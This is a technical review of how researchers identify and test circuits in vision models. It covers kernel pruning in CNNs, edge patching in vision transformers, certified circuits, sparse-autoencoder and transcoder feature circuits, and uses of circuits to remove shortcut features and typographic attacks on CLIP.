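### Pruning a network down to one feature

In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) investigated how much of a network is needed to produce a single neuron's responses. They deleted kernels, the grids of weights that connect one channel to another, while trying to keep those responses unchanged. They did not retrain the network afterwards, so the remaining kernels kept their original weights.

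Trying every combination of kernels would take far too long, so they gave each kernel a score. For a feature f and the activity a that a kernel passes on, the score is the average over positions of

|a × ∂f/∂a|

The second factor is how much the feature would change if *a* changed slightly. Multiplying it by *a* estimates how much the feature would change if the kernel's contribution disappeared. A kernel with large weights gets a low score if it is rarely active or if later layers pass on little of its effect.

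Hamblin and colleagues applied this to 60 neurons in each of several networks, including AlexNet and a version of Inception. They compared each neuron's responses to 2,000 photographs before and after pruning. Choosing kernels by gradient-based scores preserved the responses better than keeping the kernels with the largest weights, even in a version of AlexNet they had trained to keep many weights small. People who draw circuit diagrams by hand choose connections by the size of their weights, so their diagrams may leave out some connections that matter more than the ones they show.

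Neurons varied widely in how many kernels they needed to keep their pattern of responses. In the AlexNet trained for small weights, all 896 neurons in the last three convolutional layers kept nearly the same pattern with half of their kernels. With fewer, some neurons lost their pattern quickly while others kept it with one kernel in a thousand. For neuron 56 in AlexNet's third layer, 13 of 12,864 kernels were enough to produce responses highly correlated with the original ones. The resulting diagram shows every remaining connection back to the pixels. Its most important path detects a magenta dot to the right of centre, although the neuron's feature visualization suggests something much more complicated.

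This partly answers the worry that many small weights might add up to something important, since for some neurons they evidently don't, at least for ordinary photographs. But correlation doesn't measure changes in the overall strength of a response, which could matter to the next layer, and most neurons don't fit in a small diagram.

The method can also preserve a neuron's response to only some pictures, which makes it useful for studying polysemantic neurons. Neuron 9 in AlexNet's fifth layer responds to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. If the neuron detects a subtle property they share, a circuit that preserves its response to terriers should also preserve its response to cylinders. Hamblin and colleagues pruned one circuit for each category and found that the response to the other category broke down much sooner. The two circuits used mostly the same kernels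 in the first layer and diverged after that. When the researchers instead pruned circuits for two random mixtures of the terrier and cylinder pictures, the circuits were nearly the same.

The comparison with random mixtures makes this better evidence than separate feature visualizations that this neuron combines two computations. The same method also separated parts of a circle detector, which is not obviously polysemantic. A circuit pruned for the detector's response to one drawn arc still responded to arcs of other sizes, but not to arcs at other angles. A circuit for an arc at a different angle shared less than a tenth of its kernels with the first.

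### Finding circuits from a few pictures

In *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) started from pictures of a concept and let an algorithm choose the neurons, whereas Hamblin and colleagues started from a neuron that a person had to choose. For every pair of neurons in successive layers, the algorithm multiplies the earlier neuron's activity by its influence on the later one and averages the product over the pictures. It then selects a fixed number of neurons in each layer and moves back and forth through the layers, replacing neurons with more strongly connected ones until the selection stops changing.

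The researchers gave the algorithm 100 photographs of cars and asked for five neurons in each of three layers of InceptionV1. It returned all four neurons in the hand-drawn car circuit (the wheel, window and car-body detectors and the car detector they feed), along with others that respond to cars. This supports the hand-drawn circuit, since nothing in the algorithm favored an arrangement of windows above wheels. The result also shows that the original diagram left out neurons involved in the same computation.

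To test whether such circuits affect what a network does, the researchers retrained InceptionV1 on 20 classes of pictures. Every picture in a class contained the same two kinds of object, such as a tabby cat and pajamas, out of 10 kinds in all. For each object, the algorithm used 25 pictures to find a circuit, and the researchers then cut the connections between the circuit's first two layers. Accuracy fell sharply for classes that contained the object and rose slightly for the others. Cutting random neurons, or neurons chosen by the size of their weights, had almost no effect.

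After the researchers cut the sports-car circuit, the network no longer recognised the car in a picture of a sports car and a loafer, but it still recognised the loafer. It divided its probability roughly evenly among all the classes that contained a loafer.

These are removal tests, so they bear more on completeness than on faithfulness. They show that the network needs the circuit, but not that the circuit could do the job alone. The pictures also made the task easy, because the researchers had built every class from two separate parts. An ordinary class such as "zebra" has no known list of parts to check a circuit against.

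### Circuits for the categories of AlexNet

Two conference abstracts from Harvard describe circuits for all 1,000 output categories of AlexNet. In both, the researchers score connections by how much they contribute to one category's output and delete the lowest-scoring ones first. They then put the pruned circuit's output for that category back into the full network and measure how often the network identifies the category correctly. *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks* (Andrade and Konkle, 2025) also subtracts the rate at which the network picks the category when the object is absent. Without this correction, a circuit that always output "zebra" would get every zebra right.

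Andrade and Konkle used 20 pictures per category to choose the circuits and 30 new ones to test them. The circuits kept roughly half of the connections and averaged 47.5 percent by this measure, compared with 52.3 percent for the unpruned network. In *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025) found far smaller circuits, with the median category needing 5 percent of the connections to reach 85 percent of the unpruned network's score.

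The gap may come partly from the different accuracy targets and partly from comparing an average with a median, but neither abstract explains it. Because the sizes differ tenfold for the same network and the same 1,000 categories, the size of a circuit should be treated as a product of the network, the pruning procedure and how much lost performance the researchers accept.

Andrade and colleagues also found that pruning often improved the result. At its best, the median circuit scored 188 percent of the unpruned baseline, with a median of 13.3 percent of connections left. They suggest that pathways for different categories normally inhibit each other, and that pruning removes this competition. This is plausible, but it would mean that the pruned circuit is a poor model of how the full network reaches its answer, since the competition is part of that process.

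### Routes through a vision transformer

Each connection in a convolutional network has a kernel that researchers can delete. A vision transformer has no such kernels between its attention heads and MLP blocks, so Vi-CD, a method from Żukowska and colleagues, works on the contributions these components pass to each other through the residual stream.

Vi-CD first reduces the number of edges in the graph, which would be very large if every head received separate edges from every earlier component. It gives each attention block one shared input, while the block's heads still send their outputs separately. For ViT-B, the vision transformer in the main experiments, which has 12 blocks with 12 heads each, this scheme gives about 2,000 possible edges.

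The second step is to make a version of each photograph without the object. This is harder than replacing one word in a sentence, because an object covers many patches. Żukowska and colleagues used an existing dataset in which one program had outlined the object and another had filled the gap with plausible background (inpainting). For each class, they used 128 photographs that the network had classified correctly. They ran both versions of each photograph through the network and recorded what every component added to the residual stream.

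The third step is patching. Edges in the candidate circuit carry contributions from the original photograph, and all other edges carry contributions from the inpainted one. If r_u(x) is what component u contributes for the original and r_u(x̃) is what it contributes for the inpainted version, then component v receives

Σ_u [ i_uv · r_u(x) + (1 − i_uv) · r_u(x̃) ]

where i_uv is 1 if the edge from u to v is in the circuit and 0 if it isn't. Suppose that three components contribute 5, 2 and 1 for a photograph of a zebra, and 1, 2 and 0 once the zebra is gone. With all three edges in the circuit, v receives 8. With only the first edge, it receives 5 + 2 + 0 = 7. The second edge can go at no cost, because its contribution doesn't depend on the zebra. That contribution still reaches v, however, so the circuit works against a background that the rest of the network supplies.

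Finally, Vi-CD patches the edges one at a time and measures how much each patch changes the score for the correct class. If the change is below a threshold, the method removes the edge from the circuit and tests the next one in the reduced network. The researchers set the thresholds so that the circuits kept more than 80 percent of the original performance. They then judged the finished circuits by classification accuracy rather than the class score used for pruning.

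Testing every edge takes a long time, so Żukowska and colleagues compared Vi-CD with two faster methods from research on language models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of each edge by multiplying the change in its contribution by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes. This estimate can be badly wrong when the response isn't linear. For a neuron that computes max(0, x − 3), reducing x from 4 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. The gradient at x = 4 is 1, so EAP predicts a drop of 4. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient at several points between the two values. In this example, the gradient is 0 below x = 3 and 1 above it, so the average from 0 to 4 is 0.25 and EAP-IG correctly predicts a drop of 4 × 0.25 = 1.

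On ViT-B, Vi-CD circuits reached nearly perfect accuracy on their classes with fewer than 10 percent of the edges, or about 200 at most. EAP-IG needed around ten times as many edges for comparable accuracy, and using more points made little difference. EAP did little better than random choice. The results were similar for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. This is strong evidence that testing edges directly finds smaller circuits than estimating their effects does.

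The edges are also somewhat related to what the network recognises. The circuits for two breeds of corgi shared more edges with each other than with the circuit for revolvers, and the revolver circuit had most in common with those for rifles. Żukowska and colleagues also combined the edges of pairs of class circuits, and found that the combined circuits could distinguish the two classes without further training. Testing on two classes matters because a circuit that favours "zebra" for every picture would also be accurate on zebra photographs.

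### Text that misleads CLIP

CLIP's sensitivity to writing gives researchers a practical way to test a circuit. If someone sticks a paper label with "iPod" on an apple, CLIP may classify the picture as an iPod. Rajaram and colleagues looked for the neurons responsible, using pictures of red and green traffic lights. They wrote the name of the wrong colour on some pictures, and CLIP got only 3 percent of these right. From 50 sample pictures, they found a circuit for the text. They disabled it in one layer by removing 6 percent of that layer's edges, which raised accuracy to 87 percent. The gain may be smaller in other settings, because they had tried several layers and circuit sizes and the task had only two answers.

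Żukowska and colleagues tried a broader task, with 13 misleading words and the full set of ImageNet classes. They used the picture with text as the original and the same picture without text as the replacement, so Vi-CD found the edges that carried the effect of the text. They then used a technique called steering instead of deleting those edges. For each component that sends information along the edges, they calculated the average direction in which its activity changed when text appeared. When the model processed a new picture, they subtracted the component's activity along that direction.

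| Text added to the picture | Attack succeeds, before and after steering | Accuracy on pictures with text | Accuracy on pictures without text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Words along the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

The researchers adjusted the strength of the steering until attacks succeeded about 90 percent less often, so the first column mostly shows that such a reduction is possible. The accuracies are more informative. Steering against text inside the picture restored most of the lost accuracy and only slightly lowered accuracy on clean pictures. Steering against text along the border lowered accuracy on clean pictures more.

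Steering the same number of edges from outside the circuit didn't reduce the attacks until the model's accuracy had begun to fall badly. This is good evidence that the circuit contains the paths through which the text affects the model. The control gave a less clear result in a second test, which used captions with the names of weapons inserted. The unsteered model chose an altered caption for 11.7 percent of pictures. Steering along weapon circuits reduced this to about 5 percent, but steering along random edges also reduced it, to about 9 percent. Roughly 40 percent of the improvement therefore came from steering in general rather than from the choice of edges.

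### Circuits that survive a change of pictures

A circuit found from one set of zebra photographs might partly reflect those particular photographs. Żukowska and colleagues ran Vi-CD 20 times per class, each time with a different sample of 128 photographs. The overlap between runs (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) was between 0.6 and 0.8, so two circuits of 100 edges each would share between 75 and 89. Edges from attention heads varied the most.

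The researchers attribute the variation to redundancy, meaning that several overlapping sets of edges can do the same job. That is probably part of the explanation, but the overlap also grew steadily as they increased the number of photographs from 8 to 128, which suggests that some of the variation was noise from small samples.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, reduce this noise and prove a limit on what remains. Their method works with any algorithm for finding circuits. It makes 1,000 random subsets of the photographs, leaving each photograph out of a given subset with 60 percent probability, and finds a circuit from each subset. A neuron enters the final circuit only if it appears in more than 95 percent of these circuits.

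The guarantee follows from a simple argument. If someone replaces one photograph, 60 percent of the random subsets won't contain it, so their circuits can't change. At worst, the other 40 percent would all vote against a neuron that they had voted for. Its share would fall from 0.95 to 0.55, which is still a majority. With two replacements, only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the subsets are sure to stay the same, and the share could fall to 0.31. These settings therefore guarantee stability against one change. In general, with a threshold τ and a deletion probability p, the number of changes is the largest whole number r for which

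p^r ≥ 1.5 − τ

Larger sets of examples allow more deletion and stronger guarantees, which covered up to 59 changes in the experiments. The guarantee holds with 99.9 percent confidence rather than certainty because the method estimates the vote shares from a finite number of subsets.

In ResNet-101, a large convolutional network, the certified circuits reached 95 percent accuracy on ImageNet with about a third of the channels. Ordinary circuits reached 83 percent with 70 percent of the channels, and the full network reached 78 percent. The neurons the method left out often responded to things that accompany the object. For digital watches, it kept neurons that respond to watch faces and dropped many that respond to hands and wrists.

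The accuracies need caution because Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class. A circuit that labelled every picture a crocodile would score 100 percent for crocodiles. On a set of especially difficult photographs, the certified circuits reached 94 percent, compared with 7 percent for the full network. Some of that gain may well come from a bias towards the target class. A test on pictures of other classes, like the one Andrade and Konkle used, would show how much.

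A circuit can also be stable without being correct. If every photograph of a watch showed a wrist, neurons that respond to wrists would appear in almost every subset, and the method would certify them. The guarantee rules out dependence on one unusual photograph, but the circuit may still depend on a pattern found throughout the dataset.

### What a sufficient circuit leaves open

A circuit that passes a faithfulness test is sufficient for a particular task, on particular images, when everything else in the network is replaced in a particular way. This is a substantial result because it shows that the network does not need all of its connections to recognise a zebra, for example. But the full network may normally recognise zebras differently.

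*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* tests pruning on a language model with a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "when" if the name in it was female and "is" if the name was male. Pruning produced a circuit that did this almost perfectly, although nobody would expect the full model to do it. If pruning can select whichever parts give the desired answers, it can create a behaviour the full model didn't have. Studies that try to preserve what the network already does, as Hamblin and colleagues did with single neurons, are less exposed to this problem than studies that reward correct answers.

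A sufficient circuit also need not be the only one. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It combines six components by XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1:

| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
| v₄ and v₅ | x₁ XOR x₂ |
| v₆ | 0 |

The duplicates cancel, so the whole network outputs x₂. Component v₁ alone also outputs x₂, and so do v₂ and v₄ together, because x₁ XOR x₁ XOR x₂ is x₂. These two circuits share no components, and both match the network on every input.

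The toy network also shows why removing components one at a time can give a misleading result. The circuit of v₁, v₂ and v₃ outputs x₂, and removing any single component breaks it. A method that tests one component at a time would keep all three, although removing v₂ and v₃ together wouldn't break the circuit. Vi-CD also removes edges one by one, so its circuits may contain edges that the task doesn't need, and a different order might lead to a different circuit.

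Even a unique circuit would not explain what its parts represent. Vi-CD can show that a certain head's contribution to a certain MLP block is necessary to its zebra circuit, but not whether that contribution represents stripes, legs or grass. A head can carry many kinds of information at once, and an edge between two components carries all of them together. In AlexNet, Hamblin and colleagues could at least make a feature visualization for every node in their diagrams. To get comparable detail in a transformer, researchers have to divide its activity into smaller units, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder, and trace the connections between them.

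## Circuits between features found by sparse dictionaries

Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to InceptionV1 and vision transformers, hoping the learned features will be clearer circuit nodes than neurons or attention heads.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, used a common type called a TopK SAE. If x is a layer's activity at one position, the SAE computes

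z = TopK(W_enc (x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The encoder matrix W_enc gives every feature in the dictionary a score for how well it matches x, after subtracting a learned vector b. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero. The decoder matrix W_dec holds one direction for each feature. Multiplying the directions by the remaining scores and adding them up gives x̂, a reconstruction of the activity. Training minimizes the reconstruction error

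‖x − x̂‖²

over many positions and pictures. Some features never reach the top k, so this error alone would not train them. Kim and colleagues therefore add a smaller term that trains these "dead" features to reconstruct whatever the others missed.

This objective does not require features to be meaningful to people. Researchers hope that if a network stores many features on shared neurons and uses only a few at a time, the easiest way to reconstruct its activity from a few directions is to find the directions the network uses.

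Suppose two neurons store three features: cats along (1, 0), cars along (0.6, 0.8) and dogs along (−0.6, 0.8). A car of strength 5 gives the activity (3, 4). The first neuron's value is 3, which could equally come from a cat. An SAE that has learned the three directions gives scores of 3 for cats, 5 for cars and 1.4 for dogs. With k = 1, it keeps only the car, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) reconstructs the activity exactly. If a cat and a car appear together, one feature isn't enough, so k has to be large enough to cover the features usually present.

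### Curve detectors that no neuron shows

The ten curve detectors of mixed3b leave gaps at some angles. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton looked for the missing detectors by training SAEs on the first five layers of InceptionV1. These SAEs penalize the total strength of the active features instead of fixing their number. The SAE for mixed3b covered only the 5×5 branch, which contains most of the curve detectors, and had eight times as many features as the branch has neurons.

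Gorton then repeated the earlier test with drawn curves. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others filled several gaps by responding to curves at angles where no single neuron does. This is good evidence that they are curve detectors too, and it means the curve circuit mapped by hand left out part of the family.

The SAEs also separated some polysemantic neurons into simpler features. Neuron 376 of mixed3b, for example, responds to boundaries, most strongly to those with fur on one side. The SAE appears to split it into a general boundary detector and a fur boundary detector at the same angle.

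Neuron 359, a harder case, responds to curves at two very different angles. The SAE split it into one feature for each angle and a third that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a mistake and trained two more SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the double-curve feature became weaker and the two single-curve features became stronger. This supports the suspicion, but it also shows that a setting the researcher chooses can affect whether a feature seems to exist.

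Gorton describes the study as a very early report and offers examples rather than a systematic survey. In a later experiment with SAEs trained on all branches together, many features were spread across branches, so an SAE for a single branch misses some of them. Gorton's study also does not trace the connections between features.

### Feature circuits in three vision transformers

Kim and colleagues built circuits from SAE features in three vision transformers: CLIP, DINOv2, and one trained to classify ImageNet images. They trained a separate SAE on the residual stream at each layer and labelled 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in all.

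In a blind comparison, the researchers and 16 people without experience in the field rated the features as more interpretable than neurons at every layer. Features in the middle layers were the hardest to understand. Some responded to the space between two objects, or to vanishing points. Features in the earliest layers seemed meaningless until the researchers looked at single patches instead of whole pictures. One responds to an L-shaped corner when it lines up with the patch grid, but not when it falls across several patches.

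To connect the features, the researchers treat the network as a graph, which they call the residual replacement model. Its nodes are the features at each layer, plus an error node for the activity that the layer's SAE failed to reconstruct. The importance of the edge from an earlier feature u to a later feature d is

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u − u′)

Here m is the score for the class of interest minus the average score for all classes, and u′ is the median activity of u over the dataset. If u is 3 above its median, each unit of u adds 0.5 to d, and each unit of d adds 2 to the class score, the edge has an importance of 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3.

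The method builds a circuit backwards from the last layer, where it picks the k features that matter most to the class. In the layer before, it adds up each feature's edges to the features already picked and keeps the k features with the highest totals. It repeats this back to the first layer. Earlier methods added up a feature's edges to the whole next layer, so they could select a feature that mostly affected features outside the circuit.

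These edges rest on gradients, which gave poor results when Żukowska and colleagues used them to estimate edges in a vision transformer. Kim and colleagues reduce the problem by removing gradient paths through attention and normalization that add noise. They tested the circuits on 1,500 ImageNet photographs and got the following faithfulness scores, in percent:

| Type of circuit | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
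|---|---|---|---|
| Features, corrected gradients | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| Features, ordinary gradients | 74.2 | 64.1 | 52.2 |
| Neurons, corrected gradients | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| Neurons, ordinary gradients | 26.3 | 26.7 | 30.2 |
| Random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |

In all three models, circuits made of SAE features were much more faithful than circuits made of neurons, which is strong evidence that SAE features are better nodes for this kind of circuit. But in the supervised model, the gradient correction mattered about as much as the choice of nodes, raising the neuron score from 26.3 to 61.4. Some of the poor reputation of neuron circuits may therefore come from poor estimates of which neurons matter.

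Each score is the area under a curve of faithfulness at 11 circuit sizes, from no features to all of them, with any value above 1 counted as 1. A score of 94.1 therefore doesn't mean that a small circuit keeps 94.1 percent of the model's behaviour. The circuits that Kim and colleagues drew and interpreted have only three features per layer, and the table doesn't include their faithfulness. A circuit may also include error nodes, so part of a good score might come from activity that nobody can interpret.

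Kim and colleagues also measured how much the later features in a circuit weaken when the earlier ones are reset to their median values. In the supervised model, the later features lost 54.5 percent of their activity on average, compared with 35.6 percent for random circuits. The researchers also tested their own implementation of Rajaram and colleagues' algorithm, which selects units by their influence on the next layer. It produced a slightly larger drop, 57.2 percent, but its faithfulness was only 56.3. The features that best explain the model's final answer evidently differ somewhat from those that best explain one another.

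One of the drawn circuits is for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple. Features for green are prominent in the first six layers, followed by features for round shapes and then round fruits. Layer 9, counting from zero, has a feature that responds only to Granny Smiths. Some of the circuit's edges represent very little computation. Kim and colleagues found that many of the strongest edges join features with nearly the same direction, so an edge from "green" to "green" may only mean that the residual stream carried the information forward.

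The method also averages each feature over all the patches in the picture, which makes the calculation about 200 times faster but removes the spatial layout from the edges. An edge can show that windows matter to a car feature, but not that they belong above the wheels. Features for position, such as one that responds to the left side of an object, partly make up for this. The method follows the residual stream from layer to layer without showing which attention heads moved the information. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their model captures attention and MLP blocks only indirectly.

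### Reading weights between learned features

Kim and colleagues' circuits depend on the image, since both the gradients and the activity change from one image to the next. The original circuits programme sought a more general account that one could read from fixed weights. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is a learned dictionary with fixed weights between features in different layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) used CLTs to study language models, and *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) adapted them to vision transformers.

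An SAE reconstructs a layer's activity from that same activity, whereas a CLT imitates what the MLP blocks do. If x_l is the input to the MLP block in layer l, the CLT computes

z_l = φ(W_enc,l x_l)

ŷ_l = W_dec,1→l z₁ + W_dec,2→l z₂ + … + W_dec,l→l z_l

where φ sets weak features to zero and ŷ_l is the CLT's estimate of the block's output. A feature in layer 1 can thus contribute directly to the output of every later MLP block. Training reduces the difference between ŷ_l and the real output in all layers together, with a penalty for using many features.

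To find the weight from feature s to a later feature t, Chen and colleagues add up everything that s writes in the layers between them and compare it with what t reads:

w(s → t) = (Σ_l D_s,l) · E_t

D_s,l is the vector that s writes in layer l, and E_t is the vector that t reads. The dot multiplies matching entries and adds the products. The weight depends only on these vectors, so it is the same for every image. For example, if s writes (1, 0) in one layer and (0.5, 0.5) in the next, the total is (1.5, 0.5). If t reads (0.8, 0.6), the weight is 1.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.5.

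Many of these weights are misleading. Thousands of features write to and read from the same residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions, so one feature's output often overlaps by accident with what another reads. A large weight may then join two features that are almost never active together. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these accidental connections interference weights. They describe them as a central obstacle to a general account of a model's circuits, and say their group studied circuits one example at a time mainly to avoid them.

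Chen and colleagues deal with interference by multiplying each weight by how often its two features are active together:

ŵ(s → t) = P(s and t are both active) × w(s → t)

Suppose one pair of features has a weight of 2 and is active together in one case in a thousand, while another has a weight of 0.5 and is active together in one case in ten. Their adjusted weights are 0.002 and 0.05, so the second pair now ranks higher. Chen and colleagues call the resulting graph a global concept circuit.

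They tested it on 50 random ImageNet classes. For each class, they took the ten earlier features with the largest weights in its circuit and replaced their activity with its average. They repeated this with features chosen by the raw weights alone, by co-activation alone, and at random. The table gives the model's accuracy afterwards:

| Features removed | CLIP | DINO | Supervised ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
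| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Ten at random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Ten by raw weight | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Ten by co-activation | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Ten by adjusted weight | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

In CLIP, removing the features found using the adjusted weights lowered accuracy by 38 percentage points, compared with 12 for those found using the raw weights. Co-activation alone did no better than the raw weights, so the adjusted weights' advantage doesn't come merely from selecting features that are often active. The difference between adjusted and raw weights was much smaller in DINO. Removing random features from CLIP raised its accuracy by 6 points, which suggests that differences of a few points mean little.

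This result qualifies the original hope of reading algorithms from weights. The raw weights contained some information, since they consistently beat random choice, but they described the interactions between features poorly until Chen and colleagues added data on when the features are active. The hand-drawn weight diagrams of InceptionV1 also lack this activity data.

The adjusted circuit is also less general than Chen and colleagues suggest when they describe it as independent of the input. Its co-activation factor is an average over a particular set of pictures, so another set could produce a different circuit. The experiment also doesn't show that raw weights would fail as badly in InceptionV1, because it tested the weights of a trained imitation of the vision transformer. Those weights leave out any influence that passes through attention, and some of their poor performance may come from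 this omission rather than from interference.

Chen and colleagues build an instance concept circuit for a single picture. They multiply each feature's activity by its gradient with respect to a later feature, sum the results over all patches, and remove the least important nodes and edges. For a school bus, the circuit runs from features such as "blue" and "grid" through wheels and windows to working vehicles and finally school buses. In all three models, CLT circuits were more faithful than circuits from SAEs with the same dictionary size and sparsity, by an average of 24.4 percent in CLIP. These results aren't directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' because the two studies calculated edges and summarized faithfulness differently.

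### Finding and removing shortcuts

Feature circuits are useful in practice if they reveal that a model relies on the wrong thing. For instance, many ImageNet photographs of freight cars contain graffiti, and classifiers learn to treat graffiti as evidence of a freight car. Kim and colleagues examined seven classes with known problems like this. For each class, they drew the circuit for one photograph and found that the circuit contained the misleading feature. The "freight car" feature, for example, drew on features for graffiti, containers and wheels.

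They then disabled that feature and measured how well the model could tell pictures that contain only the misleading object from pictures of the real class. The average score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 0.849 to 0.848. An existing method that analyses all the training pictures of a class reached 0.917. Disabling a feature found in a single photograph worked nearly as well, so the feature evidently captures something the model uses throughout the class.

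Chen and colleagues tried to find such features automatically. For each class, they searched for features that have a large weight to the class's main feature but are seldom active at the same time. They counted how often the features were active together on images from ImageNet and two other datasets, since graffiti may be common on freight cars in one dataset and rare in another. The search found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, which earlier researchers had already identified.

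These matches are encouraging, but interference can also produce large weights between features that rarely occur together. The weights in the global circuit include a co-activation factor, which should remove many accidental connections. Still, we can't tell from two successful examples how many of the features the search finds are false positives.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether circuits can help correct a model. The Waterbirds dataset mostly shows waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, so classifiers learn to judge the bird by its background. They found one circuit for training pictures with water backgrounds and another for those with land backgrounds. They assumed that features in both circuits identify the bird and that features in only one reflect the background. They then replaced the background features with their average values.

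| Method | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| SAE features | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Hand-picked concepts (SpLiCE) | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| CLT features | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Random active features | 1.00 | 0.22 |

Accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land rose from 48 to 71 percent. The random features lowered accuracy, so the choice of features matters. However, the comparison covers only two of the four combinations of bird and background. If the change only made the model more likely to answer "waterbird", accuracy would rise for one combination and fall slightly for the other, as it did here. Results for landbirds on water would show whether this happened.

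It isn't clear that CLTs are better than SAEs for this purpose. *Inside the Visual Mind* (2026) reports that editing SAE features improved results on the worst group in Waterbirds by 48.2 percent. Its method for choosing and interpreting features also differs, and this may matter as much as the type of dictionary.

### Concept circuits without sparse dictionaries

Other researchers have built circuits from concepts without training an SAE or a CLT. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) starts with 50 pictures of a class and divides them into segments according to the network's activity. It then groups similar segments within each layer and treats the centre of each group as a concept.

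To connect two concepts, the method calculates whether a small step in the direction of the earlier concept would move the network's activity closer to the centre of the later one. The edge weight is the fraction of the later concept's segments for which it would. A weight of 0.9 means that the step would move the activity closer for nine segments in ten, however small the movement. This makes the weights easy to compare across networks, but an edge with a high weight can still have little influence on the network's answer.

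Kowal and colleagues found that suppressing these concepts reduced accuracy faster than suppressing random directions. In the three networks they studied at every layer, the number of concepts for a class peaked at about 20, roughly a third of the way through the network, and fell to about two at the end, typically the object and its background. The method gives a useful overview of a whole network, but it puts each segment in a single concept, while an SAE can describe the same patch with several features at once.

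*Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) builds circuits from single neurons rather than dictionary features. The method starts from neurons that respond unusually strongly to a picture and connects each one to neurons in the next layer that pass two tests. The later neuron's response must weaken substantially when the earlier one is set to zero, and the two must share enough of the pictures that activate them most. For one photograph of a scoreboard, the method found 17 circuits, including ones for sky, flags and clocks.

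Removing the neurons in these circuits lowered ResNet-50's average class score from 17.17 to 6.41, while removing the same number of random neurons lowered it to 15.66. In a study with 33 people, 70 percent thought the circuits captured more meaningful and diverse concepts than VCC did. But the test for shared pictures favours connections that look coherent to people, which probably helped in that study. The method also sets negative effects to zero, so it can't find inhibition, which is an essential part of the curve and dog-head circuits in InceptionV1. And because its nodes are neurons, it doesn't separate the meanings of a polysemantic neuron.

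### How much of a circuit belongs to the dictionary

Dictionaries don't reproduce a layer perfectly. Kim and colleagues accepted SAEs that left up to 15 percent of a layer's variation unexplained. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such errors as they build up. They trained CLTs that explained about 90 percent of the variation in a CLIP model's MLP outputs, then replaced the MLP blocks with them.

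Replacing the last five of the 12 blocks left accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes unchanged at 80.4 percent. Replacing the last nine reduced it to 75.4 percent, and replacing all 12 to 68.9. Replacing the blocks only for the class token didn't reduce accuracy, but this is a much easier test because the image patches still pass through the original blocks. A CLT therefore seems a reasonable stand-in for the later layers of this model, and a poorer one for the early processing of patches, where edges and curves would come from.

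A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) might reproduce a network's outputs accurately but compute them differently. A CLT feature in layer 2 can write directly to the MLP output of layer 9, so the CLT may have a single edge where the network has a chain of several steps. Chatzoudis and colleagues also tried transcoders that work within one layer and can't skip layers this way. These did about as well, with 70.1 percent accuracy after replacing every block, so we can't tell from accuracy which description is closer to how the network computes.

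The size of the dictionary also affects which features appear. Chen and colleagues tried dictionaries of 1,536 to 12,288 features. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the activity better, but their features were less likely to have a single meaning. Allowing more features to be active at once had the same two effects. The researchers chose 6,144 features as a compromise. The network doesn't determine this number, and a different choice would give the circuit different nodes.

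A more basic difficulty is that training the same dictionary twice produces different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting values. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for a language model, only 30 percent of the features appeared in both runs, and TopK SAEs were less consistent than an older type. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a layer's activity, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

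Sparse dictionaries trained on vision models also change from run to run. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) pairs the features of two dictionaries as closely as possible and averages the cosine similarity of the pairs. TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2 scored about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical dictionaries. This could mean that half the features match and half don't, or that most match only loosely. Either would make circuits harder to reproduce, because an edge is hard to find again if the features it connects change with each run.

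*Archetypal SAE* proposes building all feature directions from real data points, and reports that this makes them much more stable. But according to *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), the two runs in that comparison started from the same dictionary, so their final agreement is weak evidence for the method. In a fairer test, ordinary TopK SAEs became stable faster than archetypal ones.

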